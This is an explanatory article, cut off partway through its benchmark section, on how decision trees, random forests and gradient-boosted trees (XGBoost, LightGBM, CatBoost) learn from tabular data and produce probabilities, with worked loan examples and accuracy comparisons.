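# Random forests and gradient-boosted trees on tabular data: accuracy, opacity, and the use of their probabilities in explanation and rule extraction

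## What is tabular data, and how does one decision tree predict?

Random forests and gradient-boosted trees are machine-learning models that predict an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, from data in rows and columns. Each model combines hundreds of decision trees, which are flowcharts of simple tests. These models led accuracy comparisons on such data for about two decades. Pretrained neural networks lead the standard comparisons in 2026, but the tree models remain strong, especially on large tables. Software such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost has made them a routine tool. Nobody can follow hundreds of trees at once, so people who need reasons for a prediction use methods that compute explanations, or short lists of rules, from the model's outputs. These methods often use the probabilities the model assigns, which are derived from the individual trees.

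### A small table of loans

Tabular data is arranged in rows and columns. Each row is a case, and each column is a feature, a recorded property of the case. The columns usually hold different kinds of information, such as amounts, ratios, dates and categories. A feature such as age is meaningful by itself, whereas the features of an image are pixel brightnesses, which mean little individually. Tables vary widely in size. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) uses data sets with 55 to 577,601 rows and 2 to 440 features.

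The ten loans below are made up. Income is in thousands of dollars a year, and the debt ratio is the share of income that goes to existing debts.

| Applicant | Income | Debt ratio | Age | Region | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 0.41 | 24 | North | no |
| B | 28 | 0.52 | 45 | South | no |
| C | 31 | 0.38 | 33 | East | no |
| D | 39 | 0.44 | 36 | East | yes |
| E | 45 | 0.20 | 29 | North | yes |
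| F | 52 | 0.30 | 38 | South | yes |
| G | 58 | 0.15 | 62 | East | yes |
| H | 64 | 0.48 | 41 | East | no |
| I | 75 | 0.34 | 35 | South | yes |
| J | 90 | 0.25 | 57 | North | yes |

A lender wants to predict the last column for new applicants. This is a classification problem, because the answer is one of a fixed set of classes (repaid or not repaid). Predicting a number, such as the amount lost, would be a regression problem.

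An algorithm builds its model from rows called the training data. Test data are rows with known outcomes that were not used to build the model. Analysts keep the two separate because a flexible model can overfit, meaning that it fits chance patterns in its training rows and then does worse on new ones. When data are too scarce to set many rows aside, analysts use cross-validation. They divide the table into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served once as the test set.

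### Growing a tree

A decision tree starts with all the training rows in one group, the root. It divides them in two with a test on one feature, then divides the resulting groups in the same way. The groups it doesn't divide further are the leaves. The standard procedure for choosing the tests is CART (classification and regression trees), which dates from 1984. For each group, it tries every feature and every threshold, and keeps the test that leaves the two new groups as unmixed as possible.

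"Unmixed" needs a number, and the usual one is Gini impurity. As scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the manual page of a widely used Python library, defines it, a group in which class k makes up a share pₖ of the rows has impurity

G = Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ)

With two classes, the Gini impurity of a group is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of its rows in one of the classes. This equals the chance that two rows drawn at random from the group, with replacement, belong to different classes. A group with only one class scores 0, and an even mix of two scores 0.5. To score a test, the algorithm averages the impurity of the two groups the test creates, weighting each by its number of rows.

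Six of the ten applicants repaid, so the root has an impurity of 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. The test "debt ratio at most 0.36" splits the applicants into two groups of five. Those who pass (E, F, G, I and J) all repaid, so their impurity is 0. Of those who fail (A, B, C, D and H), only D repaid, so their impurity is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The weighted average impurity after the split is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16.

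The algorithm does the same sum for all the other candidates. Ten different values in a column leave nine places to cut, so the three numeric columns supply 27 tests, and there are three ways to set one region against the other two. Here is the best test for each feature, on the condition that each group keeps at least two applicants:

| Test | Passes: repaid / not | Fails: repaid / not | Weighted impurity |
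|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio ≤ 0.36 | 5 / 0 | 1 / 4 | 0.160 |
| Income ≤ 35 | 0 / 3 | 6 / 1 | 0.171 |
| Age ≤ 51 | 4 / 4 | 2 / 0 | 0.400 |
| Region is East | 2 / 2 | 4 / 2 | 0.467 |

Debt ratio is narrowly the best test and becomes the first split. The five applicants with low debt need no more tests. Among the other five, the best test is "income at most 35", which separates A, B and C (none repaid) from D and H (one of two repaid) and lowers the impurity from 0.32 to 0.20. Any further split would leave a group with a single applicant, so the tree stops growing. Real systems use similar limits, such as a maximum depth or a minimum number of rows per leaf. Without them, the algorithm could separate D from H by age, and the tree would then fit all ten loans perfectly, but the age split would be based on only one 36-year-old who repaid and one 41-year-old who did not.

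This procedure is greedy, meaning that it takes the best split available at each step and never revises it. It is also fast, because sorting a column once lets the algorithm score all its thresholds in one pass. But it can miss better trees. Without the two-applicant minimum, the greedy tree needs four leaves to fit all ten loans, while a tree that tests income first (at most 35) and then debt ratio (at most 0.46) needs three. Finding the best tree of a given size is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case, although newer algorithms can do it on tables with hundreds of thousands of rows. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) found that optimal trees were on average smaller and more accurate than greedy ones on 109 real data sets. Forests and boosted trees nonetheless mostly use greedy trees.

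### Leaves give probabilities, and paths give rules

To predict for a new applicant, the lender follows the tree's tests down to a leaf. The predicted probability of a class is that class's share of the training rows in the leaf. In the loan tree, an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.40 and an income of 50 reaches the leaf containing D and H, so the predicted probability of repayment is 1/2. If the lender wants a yes or no, the tree returns the most common class in the leaf.

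Each path from the root to a leaf is also a rule: a conjunction of conditions with a prediction attached. Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, describe a path as a set of upper and lower bounds on the numeric features, a set of allowed categories for the others, and a class. The order of the tests drops out, because "debt above 0.36 and income at most 35" picks out the same people either way round. The whole loan tree comes to three rules, where coverage is the share of cases that satisfy a rule's conditions:

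| Rule | Coverage | Probability of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| If debt ratio ≤ 0.36 | 50% | 5/5 = 1.0 |
| If debt ratio > 0.36 and income ≤ 35 | 30% | 0/3 = 0.0 |
| If debt ratio > 0.36 and income > 35 | 20% | 1/2 = 0.5 |

Exactly one of the rules applies to each applicant, so the tree can output only three probabilities. Two of them are certainties based on three and five loans. A larger table allows more leaves and finer steps, but a single tree's output is always a step function. Everyone in a leaf gets the same prediction, while applicants with debt ratios of 0.35 and 0.37 may get very different ones.

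### Scoring the predictions

Suppose the test data has four more loans. K and L were repaid and had predicted probabilities of 1.0 and 0.5. M and N were not repaid and had predicted probabilities of 0.5 and 0.0. These predictions get different scores under different metrics.

Accuracy is the share of cases that the model classifies correctly. It classifies K and N correctly. L and M have the same probability but opposite outcomes, so the model gets one of them wrong however the tie is broken, and its accuracy is 3/4. Accuracy ignores the model's confidence, so a correct prediction counts the same whether its probability was 0.51 or 0.99.

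ROC AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case, with ties counting as half. There are four pairs of one repaid and one unrepaid loan. The tree orders three pairs correctly and gives L and M the same score, so the AUC is 3.5/4 = 0.875. Ranking at random gives an AUC of 0.5. Halving every probability would leave the AUC unchanged because only the order counts.

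Log-loss does depend on the probabilities. For each case, it takes the probability p that the model gave to the class that actually occurred, computes −log p, and averages the results over all cases, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, K and N contribute 0, L and M contribute 0.693 each, and the average is 0.347. Log-loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If N had repaid, the tree's probability of 0 for repayment would have made the log-loss infinite. The Brier score penalizes confident mistakes less severely. It uses the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, written as 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the rest.

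These scores get worse when a tree is too small or too large. *Random Forest Calibration* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2025) works through a toy problem whose true probabilities are known. With no split, the expected Brier score is 0.50, because the model gives unlike cases the same probability. One split lowers it to 0.38. Splitting until every leaf is pure raises it to about 0.75, worse than not splitting at all, because each leaf then estimates a probability from a handful of examples. In each case, 0.35 of the score comes from randomness in the outcome that no model could remove.

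Some studies report two other measures, macro F1 and R². Macro F1 is the average of a score computed for each class from precision and recall, so rare classes count as much as common ones. Precision is the share of cases assigned to a class that belong there, and recall is the share of the class's cases that the model finds. R² is used for regression and compares the model's squared error with that of always predicting the mean. A value of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than the mean.

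### Readable but unstable

A small decision tree is one of the easiest predictive models to read. Breiman (2001), the statistician who introduced random forests, recalled showing a tree about court delays to Colorado judges. One split singled out a particular district, and afterward Breiman overheard a judge say, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. The A+ depends on size, since a tree with hundreds of leaves is hardly readable.

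A tree's explanation of its predictions can change when the training data changes slightly. If applicant H is removed from the loan table, income separates the remaining nine applicants perfectly, so it replaces debt ratio as the first test and the tree needs no others. Someone with an income of 30 and a debt ratio of 0.20 had a repayment probability of 1 under the old tree and has 0 under the new one. Removing one loan in ten is a large change, but Breiman got a quite different tree, with almost the same test error, after removing a random 2–3% of the training data. This happens when several splits are nearly as good as each other, as the scores of 0.160 and 0.171 above show. A few rows then determine which split is chosen, and every later split depends on that choice.

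How much this instability matters depends on what the tree is for. Bertsimas and Digalakis consider a physician whose model is retrained as more patients' records arrive, and may then produce a tree with different logic. In six health-care case studies, their method for choosing steadier trees improved stability by 38% on average and reduced predictive power by 4.6%. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, sees instability as closer to an advantage, because if many different trees predict equally well, a domain expert can pick the one that makes most sense. That is a fair point about choosing a model, but it also means that the chosen tree's splits are weak evidence about what drives repayment.

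Combining many trees evens out these accidents and usually gives better predictions. In Breiman's comparison on ten data sets, a random forest had a lower test error than a single CART tree on every one. The gap ranged from 24.2% for the forest against 25.3% for the tree on diabetes data to 3.4% against 12.4% on letter recognition. More recently, *XNNTab* (2025) reports results for seven data sets in which XGBoost had a higher macro F1 than a single tree on all seven, but a random forest did so on only five.

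These comparisons mostly involve greedy trees. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, objects that poor results from CART do not show that decision trees in general perform poorly. Rudin argues that optimized small trees can match far more complicated models on most tables where the outcome is noisy. On some tables, though, a small tree is much less accurate. Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, predicted household income from survey answers. A tree with four leaves reached an R² of 0.28 on new data, while an ensemble of 500 boosted trees reached 0.55.

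### What "black box" means here

Rudin's 2018 paper distinguishes two reasons for calling a model a black box. The model may be too complicated for a person to comprehend, even with full access, or it may be proprietary, so that outsiders cannot look inside. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, is a black box because it is proprietary, and Rudin suspects that its formula is not complicated.

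For tree ensembles, the term has the latter meaning. Anyone who holds the model file can list every feature, threshold and leaf value, and with enough patience can recompute any prediction by hand, but they cannot read off why the model gave that prediction. The four-leaf income tree of Liu and colleagues can be written out in four sentences, while their 500 boosted trees take 32,000 sentences, and each prediction uses one sentence from every tree.

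## How do random forests and boosted trees learn, and where do their probabilities come from?

Removing one loan from the table of ten produced a different tree. A random forest uses this instability by growing many trees on slightly different versions of the data and combining their predictions, so that the quirks of any one tree have little effect on the result. Boosting instead grows its trees in sequence, with each new tree correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Both methods produce hundreds of trees and a predicted probability, but they calculate that probability differently.

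### Growing a random forest

In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) combined two sources of randomness. One is bagging (bootstrap aggregating). For each tree, the algorithm draws n rows with replacement from the n training rows, so some rows appear several times and others not at all. A single draw misses a given row with probability 1 − 1/n, so all n draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. This probability is 0.35 for the ten loans and about 0.37 for a large table.

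The other source is a random choice of features. At every split, the algorithm draws a few features and looks for the best test using only those. Suppose it draws two of the four features in the loan table. Debt ratio has the best score at the root, so the algorithm chooses it whenever it is in the pair, as it is in three of the six possible pairs. The algorithm chooses income in two of the remaining pairs, and age when the pair is age and region. Half of the trees would therefore start with a feature other than debt ratio, even before the bootstrap samples change the scores.

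Breiman grew the trees to full size without pruning and tried using either one feature per split or log₂M + 1 features, rounded down, where M is the number of features in the table. For a table with 60 features, the second setting gives six. The error rates of the two settings differed by less than one percentage point on average, though by more on the larger data sets.

Trees grown this way predict poorly on their own. On the letter-recognition data, the average tree misclassified 19.8% of cases, while the forest of 100 trees misclassified 3.5%.

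### Why combining weak trees works

Take the outputs of B trees for one applicant. Suppose each output has variance s², meaning how much it would vary if the whole random procedure were repeated, and each pair of trees has correlation r. The sum of the outputs has variance B·s² + B(B − 1)·r·s², because there are B variances and B(B − 1) covariances to add up. Dividing by B² gives the variance of the average:

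r·s² + (1 − r)·s²/B

With s² = 1, B = 100 and r = 0.3, the variance is 0.3 + 0.007 = 0.307. With r = 0.1, it is 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109. Adding trees shrinks only the second term, so growing 1,000 trees instead of 100 at r = 0.3 lowers the variance only from 0.307 to 0.3007. Making the trees less alike reduces the variance far more, which is why random forests draw features at random.

But a tree that can't always use the best feature is noisier. Suppose the random draws raise s² from 1 to 1.5 while lowering r from 0.3 to 0.1. The variance of the average is then about 0.164, still roughly half of 0.307. Averaging does not reduce bias. If every tree tends to underestimate repayment for some group, so will the forest. This is one reason to grow the trees deep, since deep trees have low bias and averaging removes much of their variance.

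Breiman derived a similar trade-off for votes. Let m be the strength of the trees, defined as the expected difference between the right class's share of the votes and that of the most popular wrong class, and let c be the average correlation between trees. The forest's error rate is at most c(1 − m²)/m². With m = 0.6, the bound is 0.53 for c = 0.3 and 0.18 for c = 0.1. Breiman expected the bound to be loose, so it is more useful as a guide to how strength and correlation matter than as an estimate of the error.

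Breiman also proved that the error rate converges to a limit as the number of trees grows. Adding trees therefore doesn't cause overfitting, and the only drawback of a larger forest is more computing time. Other settings can still be chosen badly, for example by making leaves too small to give useful probabilities.

### Predictions for rows the trees did not use

Each bootstrap sample misses about 37% of the rows, so in a forest of 500 trees, about 184 trees never used a given row. Combining only those trees' predictions gives the row's out-of-bag prediction, and comparing these predictions with the true labels gives an error estimate without a separate test set. Breiman cited earlier evidence that this estimate is as accurate as one from a test set the size of the training data. In a small forest, it tends to overstate the error because each prediction uses only about a third of the trees.

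Out-of-bag predictions matter even more for probabilities. Suppose the trees are fully grown and a training row is equally likely to have either label, so the trees that didn't use it split their votes evenly. The trees that did use it, about 63% of the forest, put it in a pure leaf with its own label, so they all vote for that label. The whole forest then gives the label a probability of about 0.63 + 0.5 × 0.37 = 0.82, while the out-of-bag probability is 0.5. Out-of-bag values are therefore better for studying a forest through its probabilities on the training rows, because the whole-forest values partly repeat the rows' own labels.

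### Votes and averages

In Breiman's forest each tree votes for one class, and the share of trees voting for a class can serve as its probability. Other implementations, including scikit-learn's, average the class shares in the leaves. Suppose a loan applicant reaches leaves in three trees where the shares of repaid loans are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. Two of the three trees vote for repayment, so voting gives a repayment probability of 0.67. Averaging gives 1.3/3 = 0.43, which changes the predicted class to "not repaid". The results differ because voting uses only the majority class in each leaf, so the third tree's 0.1 counts the same as 0.49 would.

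A vote share measures how much the trees agree, not how often the outcome happens. If 70% of a group of applicants repay, and the trees' leaves are large enough that each tree finds a share near 0.7, then every tree votes for repayment and the vote share is 1, while the average of the trees' shares is still near 0.7.

Counting the trees' votes and averaging their leaf shares give the same probability when every leaf is pure, because each leaf share is then 0 or 1, the same as a vote. In Shaker and Hüllermeier's toy problem, for example, the tree that splits until its leaves are pure predicts only 0 or 1. A forest of 100 such trees outputs multiples of 0.01. The two methods can differ when the analyst sets a maximum depth or a minimum leaf size.

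Some analysts instead get averages by treating the labels as the numbers 0 and 1 and training a regression forest. Regression trees choose splits by variance, which for 0/1 labels is p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of 1s. This is half the Gini impurity, so under the same settings the trees are the same and only the way of combining them may change. Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and colleagues (2024), in *From Uncertainty to Precision*, trained both classification and regression forests on credit-default data. The regression forest was more accurate and its probabilities matched the observed frequencies better, which contrasts with a 2008 study by Boström. So "the probability from a random forest" is ambiguous unless one knows which calculation the software uses.

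### Boosting as gradient descent

Boosting is easiest to describe for a numeric outcome and squared error. The model starts by predicting the mean outcome for every row. The algorithm subtracts the predictions from the true values, fits a small regression tree to these differences (the residuals), adds the tree's output to the predictions, and repeats. If the current prediction for a row is 10 and the true value is 14, the next tree's target for that row is 4.

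Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, showed that boosting is a form of gradient descent, which lowers a function by repeatedly stepping in the direction where it falls fastest. Gradient descent usually adjusts a model's parameters, but Friedman applied it to the predictions, one for each training row. For each row, the downhill direction is minus the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction, which for squared error is proportional to the residual. These values can be computed only for the training rows, so the algorithm fits a tree to them and uses the tree to correct predictions for new cases.

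Gradient boosting can use the same procedure for many losses. With absolute error, for example, each new tree predicts only whether the current predictions are too high or too low, and each leaf adds the median residual of its rows, so a few extreme values have little influence. Friedman tested this on 100 simulated problems with very heavy-tailed noise. On average, the error of squared-error boosting was 364.6% above that of the best of three variants, while the error of the absolute-error version was 4.1% above it.

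For a yes-or-no outcome, the usual loss is log-loss. Adding up probabilities would be awkward, because the sum could fall below 0 or rise above 1. Boosted trees therefore add up log-odds, which can be any number:

F = ln(p / (1 − p)), and in reverse p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶠ)

The total F is the log-odds score, and the logistic function converts it back into a probability. (Friedman's formulas use half the log-odds, so they contain an extra factor of 2.) Scores of 0, 1, 2 and 4 correspond to probabilities of 0.50, 0.73, 0.88 and 0.98. If a tree adds 1 to the scores of two applicants, the probability rises by 0.23 for an applicant whose score was 0, but by only 0.03 for one whose score was 3.

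The derivative of the log-loss with respect to F is p − y, where y is 1 if the applicant repaid and 0 otherwise, so the next tree's target is y − p. An applicant who repaid and has a current probability of 0.7 gets a target of 0.3. With more than two classes, Friedman's algorithm grows one tree per class in every round, so 200 rounds with three classes produce 600 trees. To get probabilities, it exponentiates the class scores and divides each result by their sum.

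Random forests and boosted trees both add up the outputs of many trees, so XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* describes them as the same model trained in different ways. The same software can run either. A leaf in a random forest holds the share of its training rows in each class, which is itself a probability estimate, whereas a leaf in a boosted classifier holds a correction to the log-odds. The size of that correction depends on all the earlier trees, and it is not a probability estimate by itself.

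### Leaf weights and split gains in XGBoost

Friedman's method grows each tree by least squares and then sets the leaf values to suit the loss. XGBoost, which Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, introduced, derives both the leaf values and the splits from one objective. In each round it looks for the tree f that minimizes the total loss plus a penalty for complexity:

Σᵢ loss(yᵢ, Fᵢ + f(xᵢ)) + γT + ½λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

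Here Fᵢ is the current score of row i, T is the number of leaves, and wⱼ is the weight of leaf j, the amount it adds to the score. The parameter γ penalizes each extra leaf, and λ penalizes large weights.

The loss is hard to minimize directly, so XGBoost approximates it by a parabola around the current score. Let gᵢ be the first derivative of the loss for row i and hᵢ the second derivative. Leaving out terms that don't depend on the new tree, the objective becomes

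Σᵢ [gᵢ f(xᵢ) + ½hᵢ f(xᵢ)²] + γT + ½λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

All rows in a leaf get the same weight, so the sum over rows can be regrouped by leaf. Write G for the sum of g over the rows in a leaf and H for the sum of h. The leaf then contributes

G·w + ½(H + λ)w²

This is a parabola in w. Its slope, G + (H + λ)w, is zero at

w = −G / (H + λ)

Putting this weight back in gives the leaf's lowest possible contribution, −½G²/(H + λ). The gain of a split is how much it lowers the objective. If a split divides a leaf into groups 1 and 2, the gain is

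½ [G₁²/(H₁ + λ) + G₂²/(H₂ + λ) − (G₁ + G₂)²/(H₁ + H₂ + λ)] − γ

The gain from a split plays the same role as the drop in Gini impurity in a single tree. When the loss is half the squared error, g is minus the residual and h is 1, so the leaf weight is the total of the leaf's residuals divided by the sum of λ and the number of rows in the leaf. This is the mean residual, pulled toward zero by λ.

The second derivative makes this a version of Newton's method, which uses a function's slope and curvature to decide how far to step. Google's *Gradient boosting (optional unit)*, a machine-learning course page, describes two ways to use it in boosting. The first grows the tree and then applies a Newton step to the leaf values, as Friedman did for log-loss. The second also uses the Newton formula to choose the splits, as XGBoost does.

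Absolute error is awkward because its second derivative is zero almost everywhere. XGBoost used to handle it with a separate search for the leaf values, but has used a smooth approximation since version 3.4.0 (August 2026), according to the release notes in its *3.4.1 Patch Release* (2026).

### One round by hand

Consider an example with four training rows and one feature, x. Each row starts with a probability of 0.5, which is a log-odds score of 0. For log-loss, g = p − y and h = p(1 − p). The example uses λ = 1, γ = 0 and no minimum leaf size.

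| x | Label | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

A split in the middle puts the two rows with label 0 on the left, where G = 1 and H = 0.5. The right side has G = −1 and H = 0.5. The leaf weights are −1/1.5 = −0.667 on the left and +0.667 on the right. Before the split, G was 0, so the gain is ½(1/1.5 + 1/1.5 − 0) = 0.667. Splitting off only the first or last row gives a gain of 0.171, so the algorithm chooses the middle split.

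Splitting the left group again would give each row its own leaf, with G = 0.5 and H = 0.25. The gain would be ½(0.2 + 0.2 − 0.667) = −0.133, so the tree stops at two leaves. The gain is negative because the two rows have the same gradient, so separating them has no benefit, and the penalty λ counts more heavily against single-row leaves.

XGBoost multiplies the weights by a learning rate, here 0.3, before adding them, so the scores become −0.2 and +0.2 and the probabilities become 0.45 and 0.55. In the next round, XGBoost starts from these values and makes the same split, which moves the probabilities to 0.41 and 0.59. After ten rounds they are 0.20 and 0.80.

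The first tree already ranked the four rows perfectly, and later trees, trained on the same data, changed only the probabilities. With more rounds the probabilities would approach 0 and 1, because the log-loss on these four rows can always fall further. A boosted model's probabilities therefore depend on when training stops as well as on the data.

The example turned off an XGBoost setting that rejects a split if the total h on either side is below a minimum, which is 1 by default. Each side of the middle split has a total of only 0.5, so the default would block the split and the model would go on predicting 0.5 for everyone. The minimum restricts splits most where the model is already confident. At a probability of 0.5, four rows are enough to reach it, but at 0.99, where each row has an h of about 0.01, it takes about a hundred.

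### Small steps, random samples and when to stop

Multiplying each new tree by a learning rate is known as shrinkage. Friedman tested it in a simulation with 5,000 training rows. For each learning rate, this table gives the number of trees that worked best on separate data, first by a measure equal to twice the log-loss and then by the error rate:

| Learning rate | Trees for best log-loss | Twice the log-loss | Trees for best error rate | Error rate |
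|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 20 | 0.60 | 436 | 11.1% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 0.50 | 371 | 10.6% |
| 0.25 | 310 | 0.46 | 967 | 9.9% |
| 0.125 | 570 | 0.45 | 580 | 9.8% |

Smaller steps gave better results but needed more trees. Friedman couldn't fully explain the improvement. Scaling down a finished model by a constant hardly helped, so the benefit must come from how small steps change the later trees. Chen and Guestrin suggest that shrinkage reduces each tree's influence and leaves room for later trees to improve the model.

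Log-loss and error rate reach their best values at different numbers of trees, and the gap is largest at a learning rate of 1.0. At that rate, the log-loss was best after 20 trees and then got worse, while the error rate kept improving for another 400. The error rate depends only on which side of 0.5 a probability falls, so it can keep improving while the probabilities become too extreme. A model can therefore use more trees if it is needed only for yes-or-no predictions and not for probabilities.

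In practice, analysts choose the number of boosted trees by early stopping. They hold some rows out of training, compute the loss on them after each round, and stop when it has not improved for several rounds. XGBoost's default measure for classification is log-loss, which is the sensible choice if the probabilities matter. A forest doesn't need this check because its error levels off as trees are added.

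Random sampling helps boosting too. Friedman (1999), in *Stochastic Gradient Boosting*, fitted each tree to a random subset of the rows, drawn without replacement, and found that this could substantially improve accuracy and speed. XGBoost can also sample columns, a technique taken from random forests. Chen and Guestrin reported that, according to users, sampling columns prevented overfitting better than sampling rows. XGBoost has separate column-sampling rates for each tree, level and split, and their effects multiply. If all three are set to one half, only 8 of 64 features are available at a split.

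The current documentation of XGBoost lists these defaults:

| Setting | Default | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.3 | share of each leaf weight that the model adds |
| Maximum depth | 6 | at most 64 leaves per tree |
| λ | 1 | penalty on large leaf weights |
| γ | 0 | minimum gain for a split |
| Minimum child weight | 1 | smallest total h on each side of a split |
| Row sampling | 1 | every tree uses all rows |
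| Column sampling | 1 | every split may use all columns |
| Maximum bins | 256 | groups of values per numeric feature |

By default, XGBoost does no random sampling, and its learning rate is larger than the 0.1 that Friedman used in most of his simulations.

### Missing values and histograms

XGBoost handles missing values by giving each split a default direction, and rows with no value for the split's feature go that way. It learns the direction during training by computing the gain with all of these rows on the left, then with all of them on the right, and keeping the direction with the higher gain.

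If the example had a fifth row, with x missing and label 1, the middle split would have a gain of 0.921 with that row sent right, alongside the other 1s, and 0.349 with it sent left. The split would therefore send missing values right, and a new case with no x would get the higher probability. This can help when a missing value is itself informative, for example if applicants with irregular work tend to leave the income field blank. It can also go wrong if values later go missing for a different reason.

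Searching for thresholds is the slowest part of training. An exact search of a column with a million different incomes has to compare 999,999 candidate thresholds. The histogram method first puts the values into at most 256 bins. It adds up g and h within each bin in one pass over the rows, then compares only the 255 or fewer boundaries between bins. XGBoost now uses this method by default.

Choosing thresholds from a feature's percentiles, instead of searching every possible threshold, seems to make little difference to accuracy. On a physics data set with 10 million rows, Chen and Guestrin found that this approximation could match the accuracy of the exact search if the percentiles were reasonably closely spaced. However, a threshold such as "income at most 35.2" in a boosted tree may only be the edge of a bin, with no special significance for income.

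### What LightGBM changed

Microsoft designed LightGBM mainly for speed. When trees are built with histograms, most of the computation goes into passing over every row and every feature, so Ke, Meng and colleagues (2017) set out to reduce the number of both in *LightGBM*.

Gradient-based sampling keeps the rows with the largest gradients and samples from the rest. For log-loss the gradient is p − y, so a large gradient marks a row the current model gets badly wrong. With 1,000 rows, the algorithm might keep the 200 with the largest gradients and draw 100 of the other 800 at random. Each of those 100 then counts eight times, so that the rows with small gradients keep their total weight. The tree then trains on 300 rows instead of 1,000. Dropping all 800 rows with small gradients would be faster still, but it would change the mix of cases the tree learns from.

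LightGBM reduces the number of features by bundling columns that are rarely nonzero in the same row. If a table has a separate 0/1 column for each region, only one can be 1 for any applicant, so a single column can hold the same information. Finding the smallest set of bundles is NP-hard, so LightGBM uses a greedy approximation. With both techniques, Ke and colleagues reported training up to 20 times faster than conventional boosting at almost the same accuracy.

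LightGBM also grows trees leaf by leaf, splitting whichever leaf gives the largest gain. XGBoost by default splits the nodes closest to the root first, so a tree fills up one level at a time. A tree with eight leaves has a depth of three if it is perfectly balanced, but leaf-wise growth can make it as deep as seven if the best gains keep coming from one branch. Leaf-wise growth adds splits where they lower the training loss most, but it can also isolate a few unusual rows, so a limit on the number of leaves or a minimum leaf size matters more than it does when trees grow level by level.

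The libraries have since grown more alike. XGBoost now offers leaf-wise growth and a form of gradient-based sampling as options.

### What CatBoost changed

Yandex's CatBoost addresses a problem similar to the one out-of-bag predictions solve in forests. In ordinary boosting, a training row's residual is computed from a model that has already used that row's label, so it tends to differ from the residual on a new case, and the next tree learns from slightly wrong targets. *CatBoost* (Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues, 2017) calls this problem "prediction shift" and calculates its size for a simple model with two yes-or-no features and two trees of one split each. With n training rows, the model on average underestimates the second feature's effect by a fraction 1/(n − 1), which is about 1% for 100 rows and 0.01% for 10,000.

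CatBoost's remedy, ordered boosting, puts the training rows in a random order and computes each row's residual from a model that used only earlier rows. Following this procedure exactly would require a separate model for every row. CatBoost instead keeps models for the first 1, 2, 4, 8 rows and so on, which takes about 20 models for a million rows. These models share the same tree structures and differ only in their leaf values.

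CatBoost applies the same idea to categories. A common way to turn a category into a number is to use the average outcome of its training rows, pulled toward the overall average. Suppose the loan table had a column of applicants' names, all different. If the overall repayment rate of 0.6 counts as one extra row, each applicant who repaid gets (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8 and each who didn't gets (0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.3. One split on this column classifies the training data perfectly, but it is useless for new applicants, who all get 0.6. CatBoost computes each row's average from earlier rows only. No name has appeared before, so all ten applicants get 0.6 and the trees can't split on the column.

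The trees are symmetric, meaning every node on a level uses the same test. A symmetric tree of depth six has only six tests, whose yes-or-no answers lead directly to one of its 64 leaves. Sharing tests this way makes prediction fast and each tree less prone to overfitting.

Prokhorenkova and colleagues tested ordered boosting and the treatment of categories separately. Switching from ordered to ordinary boosting raised the log-loss on five of nine data sets, by 3.9% at most, and lowered it slightly on the other four. Ordered boosting helped most on two data sets with fewer than 40,000 training rows, as the theory predicts. It took about 1.7 times as long as ordinary boosting on the data set they timed. The treatment of categories mattered much more. Using averages over all rows, including each row's own label, raised the log-loss on all eight data sets tested, by between 1.1% and 57%.

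## How do tree ensembles compare with other models on benchmarks?

Benchmarks for tabular data are collections of data sets on which every model trains and predicts under the same conditions. LightGBM and CatBoost improved on earlier boosted trees, and tree ensembles generally dominated these benchmarks until about 2024. Pretrained neural networks now rank highest on the standard ones. Boosted trees are most competitive with them on tables with more than 100,000 rows and on grouped data, where the test cases come from hospitals, customers or other entities that are absent from the training data.

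### When trees came first

In *Do We Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?*, Fernández-Delgado, Cernadas and colleagues (2014) ran 179 classifiers on 121 data sets, most of them small. Random forests came first, with the best version reaching, on average, 94.1% of the highest accuracy that any classifier achieved on each data set. A support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between two classes, reached 92.3%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study did not include XGBoost, because it was first released that same year.

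XGBoost soon became a favorite in Kaggle's public prediction contests. Chen and Guestrin found that 17 of the 29 winning solutions published on Kaggle's blog in 2015 used XGBoost, and 11 used deep neural networks. These counts show what winners chose, but they are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison because contestants also put a lot of work into designing features and often combined several models.

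Controlled comparisons disagreed for years. In *OmniTabBench*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) list studies on both sides, including one that favored boosted trees on five data sets and one that favored neural networks on 11. When they drew random subsets from their own much larger collection, the ranking of the models varied widely among subsets of fewer than 50 data sets, so two careful teams could reach opposite conclusions just by choosing different data sets.

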